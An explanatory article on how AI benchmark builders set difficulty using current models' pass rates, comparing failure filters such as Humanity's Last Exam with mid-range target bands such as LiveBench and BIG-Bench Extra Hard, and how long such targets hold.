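# Setting AI benchmark difficulty by the pass rate of current models, and how long such targets last

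## What a difficulty target is and why benchmark builders set one

An AI benchmark is a set of questions or tasks with a method for scoring the answers. Researchers test many models on the same set and compare their scores. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, calls this the standard way to support a claim that a language model has, for example, mathematical ability. Company reports, research papers and policy documents rely on benchmark scores, so it matters whether the scores can distinguish better models from worse ones.

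Many builders now adjust the difficulty of a new benchmark by running current models on it before they publish. They set a difficulty target, which is either a level the best models should score below, such as 30%, or a range they should score within, such as 30% to 70%. They then discard or rewrite questions until the scores meet the target. The models they test are called reference models, and may or may not include frontier models, the most capable ones available at the time.

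### How a pass rate comes about

Difficulty targets refer to a pass rate, which in the simplest case is the share of questions a model gets right. A model that answers 150 of 200 questions correctly has a pass rate of 75%. For longer tasks, such as fixing a program, builders often let a model try the same task several times, and the task's pass rate is the share of attempts that succeed.

A pass rate is easy to calculate, but choices about how to calculate it can change the result considerably. BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems from 2022, contains 6,511 questions in 23 tasks. According to the systems-analysis.ru encyclopedia article *Big-Bench Hard*, its headline score is the plain average of the 23 task scores, so a task with 146 questions counts as much as one with 750. Random guessing would score about 25.7%, because many of the questions are multiple choice. A cap of 30% on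 a test like that would leave models barely above chance.

A model's pass rate also depends on the prompt and the scoring program, so any difficulty target expressed as a pass rate does too. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, scored one model twice on the same civics questions. The model got 20.8% when their program sent only the question and searched the free-text response for an answer letter. It got 93.9% when the prompt included instructions to put the final letter in a marked box.

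### Why scores near the ceiling are a problem

Suppose model A answers 190 of a test's 200 questions correctly (95%), and model B makes half as many mistakes and answers 195 correctly (97.5%). The usual estimate of the random error in a score *s* on *n* questions is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), which gives about 1.5 percentage points for A and 1.1 for B. With these errors combined, the gap would have to exceed about 3.7 points to pass the conventional 95% test for a real difference, but it is only 2.5. Comparing the models question by question helps somewhat, since both took the same test, but not enough. Even if B got everything right that A did and five more, two equally good models that differed on five questions would have all five favor the same model one time in sixteen, which is more than the 5% the test allows.

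If harder questions lower A's score to 50%, and B again makes half as many mistakes, B scores 75%. Random error is larger in the middle of the scale, so the gap needed to tell the models apart rises to about 9 points, but the actual gap grows to 25 points.

The easier test lacks headroom, the distance between the best current score and the highest score the benchmark allows. That maximum may be lower than 100%, since a perfect model would still lose points wherever the answer key is wrong. A benchmark is saturated when the top models score so close to the maximum, and to each other, that it no longer separates them. For example, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) lists the five best models on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, at 98.2% to 99.2%, a difference of five questions between first and fifth. By the paper's measure, nearly half of 60 widely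 used language-model benchmarks show high saturation.

A saturated benchmark can still be useful. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that transcripts of correctly solved questions still carry information about how well a model will do on harder ones. Akhtar and colleagues point out that near-perfect scores on a sound test may mean that models have mastered the skill. But ranking the best models by score requires a harder test, and the obvious way to make sure a test is hard enough is to try it on those models first.

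### How BIG-Bench became BIG-Bench Hard

A large group of researchers built BIG-Bench from more than 200 text-based tasks that they meant to be too hard for the language models of the day. By 2022, the strongest model in its published results had already beaten the average human rater, who had answered samples of the same questions, on about 65% of the tasks. That year, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues returned to the collection to find the tasks that models still could not do.

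systems-analysis.ru sets out the selection step by step. The team started from 209 tasks. They removed those with more than three subtasks, those with fewer than 103 examples, those without human scores and those whose answers a program could not check by multiple choice or exact matching. That left 78. Next they dropped the 42 tasks on which the best reported model had beaten the average rater, which left 36. They then took out 13 more by hand, because the tasks needed highly specialised knowledge, were ambiguous or took impractically long to work through; tracking the state of a chess game was one example. The remaining 23 tasks became BIG-Bench Hard. Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, give the same criteria more briefly and leave out the removal by hand.

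Only one of these steps depended on how models scored. It was a pass-rate cap, a builder's rule that chosen current models must score below a stated level. The cap for each task was the average rater's score on that task. Raters averaged 67.7% across the 23 tasks, so a task could stay eligible even if a model did fairly well on it. Codex, an OpenAI model of the time, averaged 56.6% on the finished benchmark when it answered directly. "Hard" in the name meant harder for certain models than for certain people in 2022. Some of the 13 tasks that the team removed by hand were harder still, so the benchmark did not contain the hardest part of BIG-Bench.

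### Where a cap can apply

Suzgun and colleagues applied their cap to whole tasks, where a task is a type of problem, such as sorting words or following a series of swaps. They kept or dropped each task without changing it. A builder can also rewrite a task until models score below the cap. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), the successor to BIG-Bench Hard, reworked each task until both of its reference models scored below 70%. A cap on a task limits only the average score across its questions, so the task can still contain plenty of questions that models answer correctly.

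A cap on each question is much stricter. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, tested every proposed question against leading models before human review and rejected it if the models answered correctly. Such a failure filter pushes the reference models' starting score towards zero, whatever the questions are about, because it removes the ones those models would have answered correctly.

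A builder may instead set a target only for the overall score, as a range called a target band. This is the loosest kind of target, because the builder can mix easy and difficult questions to reach it. A score inside the band does not by itself make a benchmark informative. If half the questions were trivial and half were impossible, every model would score 50% and the benchmark would not distinguish between them.

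Builders can also steer a benchmark's overall score with a rule about individual questions. Huang and colleagues did this with a set of questions about everyday life in Taiwan. They ran seven models on 2,665 questions and kept the 1,696 that at least one model got wrong. This filter is far milder than the one behind Humanity's Last Exam, because it kept a question even if six of the seven models answered it correctly. Removing the other 969 questions lowered the models' average score from 73.2% to 57.9%, with individual models scoring between 46.9% and 74.6%. The team wanted scores around the passing margin, but the rule they fixed applied to individual questions, and the exact range of scores resulted from it.

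### Low scores that nobody aimed at

Models often score low on new benchmarks, but many of these low scores were not targets set by the builders. When MATH, the larger collection from which MATH-500 comes, appeared in 2021, the best model in its paper scored 6.9%, according to Akhtar and colleagues. The MATH problems came from mathematics competitions, whose organisers had written them for school students. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions from 2023, the best score at release was GPT-4's 38.8%. Its builders had judged difficulty by how people answered the questions.

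The difference affects what a low score shows. The 6.9% on MATH was evidence about the models, because nobody had removed the problems they could solve. Under a failure filter, a low score is partly a result of the filter. Phan and colleagues write that low accuracy on their benchmark highlights a significant gap between current models and human experts. That gap may well exist, but rejecting every question that models answer correctly would produce low scores from almost any pool of questions, so judging the gap's size requires accounting for the filter.

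Whether builders set a difficulty target or only report scores also affects what counts as failure later. If they say that top models should score below 70%, a higher score from the next model would prove them wrong, but it wouldn't contradict a report that the best model scored 38.8% at the time. Builders have set a target if their account of how they made the benchmark includes a rule that ties the choice of questions to model scores, and a table of results at release is not enough to show this.

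### What became of BIG-Bench Hard

In the paper that introduced BIG-Bench Hard, Suzgun and colleagues showed that a model could already exceed the benchmark's cap. They first prompted Codex with three sample questions and their answers, and it beat the average human rater on five of the 23 tasks. When the samples also included the reasoning behind each answer, a method known as chain-of-thought prompting, Codex beat the average rater on 17 tasks, and its average score rose from 56.6% to 73.9%. The model and the questions were the same, so part of the difficulty found by the selection rule came from asking models to answer without working through the problem.

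Newer models then raised the best scores on BIG-Bench Hard above 90%. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* (2024) reports 93.1% for that model, against 89.2% for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and 86.8% for Anthropic's earlier Claude 3 Opus. With scores this high, developers stopped including the benchmark in their reports, and *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* gives this as a reason for building a replacement. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the reports on GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 also give no score for MATH-500 or for MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic subjects. It cautions that a developer may drop a benchmark for reasons of cost or strategy, so its absence from a report does not prove saturation.

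Whether BIG-Bench Hard is saturated is open to dispute. Akhtar and colleagues classify it as unsaturated because their measure depends on how far apart the top five scores are relative to random error. The builders of its successor considered it saturated because the best scores were close to the ceiling. Both can be right about the numbers, since the top five scores in Anthropic's table are spread widely, from 82.9% to 93.1%, but leave little room for improvement.

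A difficulty target can therefore stop holding well before the benchmark stops being useful. A benchmark's calibration lifetime is how long the best models' pass rates stay within its stated cap or band. Its discriminative lifetime is how long it still separates models. BIG-Bench Hard had a calibration lifetime of roughly zero, but its discriminative lifetime extended at least into 2024.

### Four views and what divides them

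There is no agreement on how the builders of the next benchmark should use model scores. Four views are in play:

- Keep only the questions that current models fail, so that the benchmark starts with as much headroom as possible.
- Aim for the middle of the scale, because questions that some models pass and others fail do the most to separate them.
- Ignore model scores, choose questions for the skill or the work that they represent, and accept whatever scores follow.
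- Treat every set of questions as temporary and keep replacing tasks as models improve. *LiveBench* (2024), for example, replaces about a sixth of its questions at each update.

Much of the disagreement comes down to four questions that evidence can help settle. The first is how much longer models take to catch up when they start from a lower score. If the difference is a few months, the case for extreme difficulty is much weaker. The second is how long published targets have held in practice. The third is whether the questions that every model fails are really hard or whether many have wrong answer keys or faulty scoring, since a filter that selects for failure keeps both kinds. The fourth is whether filtering against particular models distorts later comparisons by putting those models at a disadvantage against rivals that the builder never tested.

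## The case for keeping only questions that current models fail

Keeping only the questions that current models get wrong means setting a pass-rate cap at or near zero. The best-known benchmark of this kind is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written academic questions. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, built it with Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models. Both had seen models master one test after another and wanted one that would last longer.

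The Center for AI Safety put out a call for questions, *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam*, in September 2024, days after OpenAI previewed its o1 model. According to the call, OpenAI's newest model scored around the ceiling on all the most popular benchmarks, so researchers could no longer track how far models were from expert level. When the first results came out, Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, cited the MATH benchmark as a precedent in Scale AI's announcement, recalling that few people had predicted scores would rise from single digits in 2021 to above 90% three years later. If models can improve that fast, a benchmark on which they start at 40% leaves much less room to measure progress than one on which they start at zero.

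A zero score is also easy to understand. Anyone can grasp that every leading model gets a set of questions with known answers wrong, even if they don't know what an average score on another test would mean. Hendrycks claimed only that there were still "some expert closed-ended questions that models are not able to answer". Tung Nguyen, who contributed more questions than almost anyone else, went further, telling Texas A&M University (2026) that the exam helps people understand where AI systems are strong and where they struggle. It can show where they struggle, but the organisers rejected the questions that would have shown their strengths.

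The third attraction is that contributors can find out at once whether a question qualifies by running the models on it. They could not check a single question against a target band for the whole benchmark, because the overall score also depends on everyone else's questions. An immediate check matters in a project with nearly 1,000 contributors at more than 500 institutions.

### How the organisers built Humanity's Last Exam

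The organisers asked for original questions with a single answer that other experts would accept and that a quick web search would not find. They strongly encouraged contributors to have at least five years' experience in a technical job or to be doctoral students or above, because undergraduates' questions had proved too easy in early trials. As a rule of thumb, a question was probably too easy if a randomly chosen undergraduate could understand it. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper, and contributors with more accepted questions were listed higher.

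Phan and colleagues first screened out questions that the reference models could answer. They used four models for questions that included an image: GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For text-only questions they added two more OpenAI models, o1-mini and o1-preview, which could not read images.

The rule accepted a question with an exact answer, such as a number or a name, only if every model got it wrong. For multiple-choice questions, which had five or more options, it let one model be right, to allow for lucky guesses. If six models each guess independently among five options, all six will be wrong only about 26% of the time, so requiring every model to fail would throw out most of the questions that no model knew how to answer. Allowing one correct answer would keep about 66% of them.

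The paper also states the multiple-choice rule as a requirement that the models do worse on average than random guessing. With six models and five options, the two versions agree, because one correct answer in six is 17%, below the 20% expected from guessing, and two would be above it. They disagree for image questions, which are tested on four models. One correct answer in four is 25%, so the question would fail this version of the rule but pass the other.

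The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000, a little under a fifth, produced questions that the models failed. Some attempts were probably revisions of the same question, since the guidelines encouraged contributors to change details such as the number of options when a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning.

People then reviewed the 13,000 questions in two rounds. Scale AI recruited reviewers with graduate degrees through Outlier, its platform for hiring experts, and trained them. In the first round, one to three reviewers scored each question against a standard rubric and suggested improvements, which the contributor could make. In the second, organisers and expert reviewers chose from the questions rated good or outstanding. The organisers did not expect reviewers to check every solution in full, so some answer keys could still be wrong.

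*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* version of the paper, gives an intermediate figure of 6,000 candidate questions. The organisers drew a public set and a private set from these, and held back the private set to detect models that had memorised the public questions. The public set had 3,000 questions when it was released in January 2025. The organisers then paid outsiders to report errors, and looked for questions that a model could answer with web search but not without it. They removed the faulty questions and those that were easy to look up, which left 2,500, or one for every 28 attempts.

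### How to read the first scores

On the original 3,000 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4o scored 3.3% and o1 scored 9.1%, according to The Decoder's *Frontier models fail hard at "Humanity's Last Exam"*. On the final 2,500, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. The low scores were intentional, according to a University of Sydney (2026) commentary.

Phan and colleagues agree that the scores are low partly by design. They explain that the four models scored above zero, despite having all been used in the filtering, because models do not respond identically every time. A model that failed a question during filtering may get it right later. The organisers chose to leave these questions in rather than keep testing and removing questions until the scores reached zero. They warn that "small inflections close to zero accuracy are not strongly indicative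 of progress".

The warning also applies to comparisons between these models. The gap between GPT-4o's 2.7% and o1's 8.0% is too large to be random error on 2,500 questions. But the organisers kept most of these questions because both models had failed them, so the gap partly reflects how often each model changes its answer from one run to the next.

Guessing also makes scores this low hard to interpret. About 24% of the questions are multiple choice. Someone who guessed at all of those and left the rest blank would score up to 4.8%, which is more than three of the four models scored. Those three models did not necessarily know less about the subjects than a guesser, because the organisers had selected questions on which the same models had already picked wrong options.

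The same models look much better in the submission log. Most question writers were academics and researchers trying to defeat the models for a reward of money and co-authorship, and about four in five of their attempts failed. For an exact-answer question, that means at least one of the reference models answered correctly. An account of what models could not do in late 2024 would need to include this four-in-five figure alongside o1's 8%.

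A model's failure on a question also did not show that the question was worth asking. The organisers accepted questions about trivia and local customs as well as graduate-level science, and asking about obscure facts is one of the easier ways to make a model fail. Niels Rogge, an AI specialist quoted by The Decoder at the time, thought that memorising such facts mattered less than practical ability. Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, wanted to know how well a model would do as an intern. The organisers tried to limit the problem by telling contributors to avoid trick questions and having experts review every submission. They also stated that a high score would show expert-level performance on questions with definite answers but would not by itself show that a model could do research independently.

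Phan and colleagues did not expect the scores to stay low for long, and wrote in January 2025 that models could plausibly exceed 50% by the end of that year. Hendrycks was more cautious in the announcement, saying nobody could predict how quickly models would advance. The *Nature* version, published in January 2026, omits the forecast, and the highest score in its table is 25.3%, for GPT-5. According to Neuroscience News, leading models were scoring about 40% to 50% soon afterwards.

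The organisers had said they wanted the exam to stay relevant as models improved, the Khaleej Times reported in 2024. A forecast of 50% within a year is consistent with that aim, and with the argument for headroom, if they wanted the exam to keep distinguishing between models for a long time. At 50%, it would no longer show that models fail expert questions, but it would separate good models from better ones more reliably than it did at 5%.

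### ZeroBench and BrowseComp

Two other benchmarks from 2025 required that current models fail their questions, with quite different results. One, ZeroBench, tests whether models can reason about images. According to Inspect Evals' *ZeroBench*, a guide to running the benchmark from a collection that the UK government hosts, twenty people wrote 140 questions for it. They were told to make the questions as challenging as possible, to require several steps of reasoning and to make a difficult visual element essential to the answer. One question shows shelves of bottles and asks how much a shopper would save by using a loyalty card to buy every bottle of one brand from the top three shelves. The benchmark's builders then tested, reviewed and filtered the questions, and kept 100. None of the commercial models in their paper answered any of these correctly.

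ZeroBench kept 71% of its candidate questions, while 19% of the candidates for Humanity's Last Exam got through its model check. This suggests that models' zero score on ZeroBench came more from how people wrote the questions than from discarding those that models could answer, although the writers may have tried their drafts on models before submitting them.

OpenAI's BrowseComp tests systems that search the web for answers. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025), each question writer picked a person, place or thing and then collected properties that together identified only it. One question asks for a short-lived 1990s television series and gives only facts about the backgrounds of three of its actors. A proposed answer is easy to check, but finding it may take a very long search.

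The writers had to make sure that another person could not answer each question within ten minutes. They also had to confirm that ChatGPT failed it, with and without web browsing, and that an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research, a system built for long searches, failed it too. They collected 1,266 questions this way.

Most of the systems that OpenAI then tested scored below 10%. The best one, which used specialised methods and a great deal of computation, scored about 50%, even though every question in BrowseComp had passed a failure filter. A failure filter shows only that certain models failed when the builder ran them in a certain way. A system that searches for longer, or the finished version of one that the builder tested in an early form, may do far better on the same questions.

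### When every model scores zero

If the filter works perfectly, every model scores zero and the benchmark cannot rank them. Allabadi and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared three search systems (one from Anthropic, one from Google and the freely available Open Deep Research) on a test set of 60 questions from BrowseComp. All three scored 0%. They may not have been equally good, since a system able to solve 3% of such questions would get none of 60 right about one time in six.

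Defenders can reply that the tie at zero lasts only until some system begins to succeed, and that early successes then stand out. Allabadi and colleagues changed Open Deep Research to break each question into parts and search for them one after another. The new version solved six of the 60 questions, while the original had solved none. Two equally good systems would split six to nothing only one time in 32, so even this small gain passes the conventional test of statistical significance. A six-to-nothing split would be just as significant between two systems near the ceiling, but they would have little room left to improve.

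On this view, a benchmark that keeps only questions current models fail is meant for the next generation of models, since older benchmarks can rank the current one. ZeroBench's builders made it difficult for that reason. Scores on BrowseComp have risen well above zero, with Steel.dev's leaderboard listing Claude Opus 5 at 90.8% in July 2026.

A score of zero doesn't clearly show what models cannot do, because the result depends on how many tries they get. In reruns of ZeroBench in May 2025, GPT-4o answered none of the 100 questions with one attempt at each and about one with five, while o1 answered one with a single attempt at each. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), which tests models on research-level mathematics, found a larger effect. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Deep Think tried each of 100 questions three times. It was right in 47% of its attempts but solved 56 of the questions at least once.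 A builder who filtered on one attempt would therefore keep some questions that the same model could solve on the next.

Results on the same benchmark suggest that a zero cap has become much harder to meet. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, solved 91 of the questions. After four stages of testing with various models, only one question remained unsolved, so a strict failure filter applied now would leave a benchmark of one question. In 2024, Humanity's Last Exam could reject four in five submission attempts and still have 13,000 questions to choose from. With today's models, a similar project would need far more submissions or much harder ones, and a larger share of the surviving questions might be faulty.

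ZeroBench divides its 100 questions into 334 easier subquestions to distinguish between models that tie at zero on the full questions. The subquestions are based on the steps a person would take to reach the answer. For the loyalty card question, one subquestion covers only the price of a single bottle without the discount. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, scored zero on the main questions with one attempt at each, but got 16.5% of the subquestions right.

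## The case for aiming at a middle range of scores

Scores near zero or 100% separate models poorly, so other builders aim for mid-range scores by looking for questions that only some current models answer correctly. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) points out that the difficulty of these questions is close to the limit of what the best models can do, so the questions that are useful change as models improve.

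Specialists in educational testing developed the statistics behind this view decades before language models existed. Their theory explains why a pass rate of 50% is best for telling test-takers apart, and how much of that ability a test loses as its pass rate moves away from 50%.

### Why questions near 50% reveal the most

Item response theory places the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question on the same scale. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, apply it to language models with this formula:

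*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *p* is the chance that a model of ability *θ* correctly answers a question of difficulty *b*. As ability rises, *p* follows an S-shaped curve that passes through 50% where ability equals difficulty. The question's discrimination, *a*, sets how steeply the curve rises at that point.

A question's information measures how much an answer narrows the estimate of the model's ability. For this curve, it equals *a*²*p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is 50%. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains *p*(1 − *p*) as the uncertainty about the answer. If a model is almost certain to fail a question, the tester learns little from seeing it fail.

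The formula holds even though a score's random error is largest in the middle of the scale, because the score also responds most strongly to ability there. If a small improvement raises a model's score from 50% to 51% on one test, the same improvement would raise it from 2% to only 2.08% on a much harder test, roughly a thirteenth as much. Random error is smaller on the harder test too, but only by a factor of about 3.6, so that test measures ability about 3.6 times less precisely. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) gives the error in an ability estimate as one divided by the square root of the total information. The harder test therefore needs about 13 times as many questions to match the first test's precision.

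| Pass rate | *p*(1 − *p*) | Questions needed to match 200 at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 200 |
| 30% or 70% | 0.21 | about 240 |
| 15% or 85% | 0.13 | about 390 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.09 | about 560 |
| 5% or 95% | 0.05 | about 1,050 |
| 2% or 98% | 0.02 | about 2,550 |

A question that a model has a 30% to 70% chance of answering correctly gives almost as much information about its ability as one at 50%, and a question at about 15% or 85% still gives half as much. The information falls quickly below 10%. GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam. If its chance of success had been 2.7% on every question, the exam would have measured its ability about as precisely as 260 questions at 50%.

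Guessing raises the best pass rate for multiple-choice questions, because luck accounts for much of any low score. With the standard adjustment for guessing, four-option questions are most informative at a pass rate of about 68%, and a question at 30% gives only about a fifteenth as much information. A band of 30% to 70% therefore suits open-ended questions better than multiple-choice ones.

A pass rate also doesn't measure discrimination. Because information grows with the square of *a*, a question at 10% with twice the usual discrimination gives more information than an ordinary question at 50% (0.36 against 0.25). A question may have a pass rate near 50% only because it is ambiguous or its answer key is wrong. Hofmann and colleagues found that many low-discrimination questions were mislabelled. A builder who looks only at pass rates could keep such questions and drop better ones.

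The *p* in the formula is specific to one model and one question, so a question with a 50% pass rate for one model may have a 5% pass rate for another. Hofmann and colleagues illustrated this by simulating how a model's performance on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, changes during training. Very easy questions were the most informative at the start of training, and very difficult ones were the most informative at the end.

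Their solution is to give each model different questions, choosing each one to be the most informative given the model's answers so far. On MMLU, this gave more valid and less noisy results than random sampling with fifty times as many questions. A fixed benchmark gives every model the same questions, so its builder has to decide which models should score in the middle.

### A trial on agent leaderboards

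Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, tested the middle-range idea on eight benchmarks for agents, systems in which a model uses tools over many steps. Because running agents is expensive, Ndzomga looked for tasks that an evaluator could skip without changing the ranking, and proposed keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved.

Ndzomga compared the resulting rankings with those from the full benchmarks, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Rankings from the mid-range tasks averaged 0.91, compared with 0.82 for random sets of the same size and 0.64 for sets of the hardest tasks.

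The easiest tasks did almost as well as the mid-range ones, at 0.89. On several benchmarks most tasks were hard, so the easiest tasks were largely the mid-range ones. On USACO, a collection of programming-competition problems, the two sets overlapped by only 14%, and the mid-range tasks did clearly better (0.94 against 0.86).

The poor result for the hardest tasks is weaker evidence against difficult benchmarks than it looks. Tasks that no agent solves have no influence on the full ranking, so a set made up mostly of them was bound to reproduce it badly. The rankings also included weak agents, so a task that only 10% of all agents solve may be one that the best agents solve half the time, which would make it ideal for comparing them. For anyone interested in frontier models, pass rates from those models are therefore more useful than pass rates from the whole leaderboard.

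Selecting for the middle also makes the score harder to interpret. In *Evaluating More with Less*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026) looked for small sets of tasks that would predict an agent's score on a full benchmark. Such a set has to resemble the whole. By choosing 100 tasks of varied types and lengths from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, they estimated one agent's full score to within 0.8 percentage points. If a builder instead picks tasks that models pass about half the time, a score of 50% does not mean that a model can do half of the work in that field.

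### LiveBench's target band

LiveBench gave each of its 18 tasks 40 to 100 questions, from easy to very challenging, "loosely aiming" for the top models to succeed on 30% to 70% of each task. Its questions were also meant to be replaced as models improved, so this range only had to suit the models of the time.

*LiveBench* reports that OpenAI's o1-preview came first with 64.7% and a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet came second with 58.5%. The fifteenth of 40 models scored 50.1%, so the top fifteen were all in the upper half of the band. With 1,000 questions, a gap between two of these models must exceed roughly 4 points to be distinguishable from random error. First place was therefore clear, but the 0.3-point gap between second and third was within random error.

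Some scores fell outside the band. o1-preview averaged 74.6% on the instruction-following tasks, and an experimental version of Google's Gemini averaged 80.1%, so each must have exceeded 70% on at least one task. The word "loosely" allows for this. The builders also report that no current model scores above 70% on LiveBench as a whole, but this is a result rather than a target.

### How BIG-Bench Extra Hard met its cap

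A middle range has a minimum score as well as a maximum. BIG-Bench Extra Hard, by a team mostly at Google, set only a maximum, requiring two reference models to score below 70% on every task. It has a harder counterpart, newly written or adapted, for each of the 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard. Each task has 200 questions, except one that has 120.

One reference model was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a general-purpose model. The other was Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental, a specialised reasoning model that writes out long chains of reasoning before answering. The team chose them partly for their speed, because they had to run both on every draft of a task. If a draft was too easy, they added a new kind of difficulty or replaced the task, then ran the models again.

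The Boolean-expressions task took several attempts. The original version asked whether an expression such as "(not True) or False" was true. The team first made the expressions much longer, but the reference model remained accurate however many clauses they added. From its answers, they found that it was evaluating the whole expression as a line of Python code. They then replaced some of the "True" and "False" values with statements such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa", which Python cannot evaluate. The final version gives five expressions and asks which one is true.

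OpenAI's o3-mini scored 67.0% on this task, while GPT-4o scored 22.5%, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. Besides logic, the new version tests whether a model can judge the statements and keep track of them. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* acknowledges that the result also depended on the choice of reference model. If that model had not used code, the team might have only made the expressions longer and published a task that was easy for any model that used code.

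#### Two averages, two impressions

The paper gives each model two overall scores: the share of all questions it answered correctly and a headline score. The best general-purpose model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, answered 23.9% of the questions correctly and had a headline score of 9.8%. For the best reasoning model, o3-mini, the figures were 54.2% and 44.8%.

The headline scores are harmonic means of the 23 task scores. The team added 1 to each task score, which avoids dividing by zero, and then divided the number of tasks by the sum of the reciprocals. A harmonic mean gives low scores much more weight than an ordinary average. If a model scored 90% on one task and 10% on another, its ordinary average would be 50%, but its harmonic mean by this method would be just under 20%.

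| Model | Share of all questions correct | Harmonic mean of task scores |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | 54.2% | 44.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 34.9% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23.9% | 9.8% |
| GPT-4o | 22.3% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 19.7% | 8.0% |

The choice of average changes the ranking. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, answered more questions correctly than any of the general-purpose models. But it scored zero on two tasks, finding meeting times in several calendars and tracking the properties of many objects, so its harmonic mean was lower than those of both Gemini models.

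The team sensibly wanted to reward models that reason well across all the tasks, so they chose the harmonic mean, but this makes the headline score very sensitive to a few answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered one of the 200 calendar questions correctly. If it had answered three correctly, its headline score would have risen from 9.8% to 11.0%, even though the benchmark has 4,520 questions. The team also found that most of the scores below chance came from models whose long answers broke down before they reached a conclusion, so those scores partly reflect a limit on output length.

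#### Why a 70% cap led to such low scores

The reasoning model the team used as a reference scored 20.2% overall by the harmonic mean, whereas a model that scored just under 70% on every task would score just under 70% by either average. The team set a maximum score for the reference models on each task but no minimum, so a task qualified whether the models scored 69% or 2%. The hardest tasks then pulled the harmonic mean down.

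The cap nevertheless put most of the strongest tested model's scores in a middle range. o3-mini scored between 30% and 70% on 14 of the 23 tasks, below 30% on four and above 70% on five (four, according to the paper's text). Gemini 2.0 Flash scored below 30% on 15 tasks. The benchmark was therefore better suited to measuring new reasoning models than to comparing the general-purpose models of early 2025, although one of the two reference models was general-purpose.

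### APEX-Accounting and the move to harder tasks

By July 2026, a team could write realistic professional tasks and find them too easy for frontier models before release. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train and test AI, built with the finance-software company Ramp. Accountants wrote tasks set at the end of a month in invented companies, each with its own accounts, spreadsheets and invoices. Frontier models scored consistently high on the 599 candidate tasks, which left little room to tell the models apart.

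The builders therefore kept only the hardest companies. They ran Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro on companies with at least 16 approved tasks. For each company, they averaged the models' scores on its 16 hardest tasks, then selected the 11 companies with the lowest averages. The ten hardest became the benchmark, with 160 tasks, and the other supplied ten public practice tasks. This rule selects tasks by model scores but sets no target score, so there is no published target for a later model to exceed.

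After this selection, the nine models on the leaderboard scored between 24.4% and 56.4%, with Claude Fable 5 in first place. Experts wrote a checklist for each task, with about 14 items on average, and models get partial credit for the share of items their answer satisfies, averaged over three attempts. Of the 36 pairs of models, 34 differed by more than random error would explain, even though the benchmark has only 160 tasks.

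If only fully correct answers count, scores on the same benchmark are close to the bottom of the scale. Claude Fable 5 completed 9.5% of tasks in a single attempt, while Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and Grok 4.5 were nearly tied at 4.1%, 4.0% and 4.1%. With partial credit, those three scored 48.0%, 42.7% and 40.8%, which put Opus 4.8 significantly ahead of the other two. Some of this extra precision would come from having 14 marks per task instead of one, whatever the pass rate. Even so, a builder can move scores into the middle of the scale by changing how tasks are scored, without making the tasks easier.

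The measure that best separates models may not matter most to users. A company that wants its accounts closed without supervision needs fully correct work, so the 9.5% figure is more relevant to it than the 56.4%.

### How much room a middle start leaves

One objection to a middle range is that a benchmark on which the best models start at 50% or 70% has little room left for improvement. *ActuBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning problems for actuaries, instead builds its multiple-choice part from the 100 questions that the tested models most often got wrong, about half of the pool. The paper's justification is that fixed benchmarks saturate quickly and that the hardest questions can still separate the best models.

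The S-shaped curve shows roughly how much less room for improvement a test leaves when models start in the middle range. Suppose all the questions on a test are equally difficult and have a discrimination of 1. A model that starts at 50% then has to gain 2.2 units on the ability scale to reach 90%, and one that starts at 70% has to gain only 1.4. A model that starts at 2% has to gain 6.1 units, nearly three times as much as one that starts at 50%.

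The extra distance is of limited use because the model scores below 15% for the first 2.2 of those 6.1 units, where each question gives about half the maximum information or less. A test that starts at 15% still leaves 3.9 units before 90%. By this reckoning, a builder who wants reasonable precision now and a long life for the test should set the difficulty so that the best models initially score about 15%, which is below LiveBench's band but well above zero.

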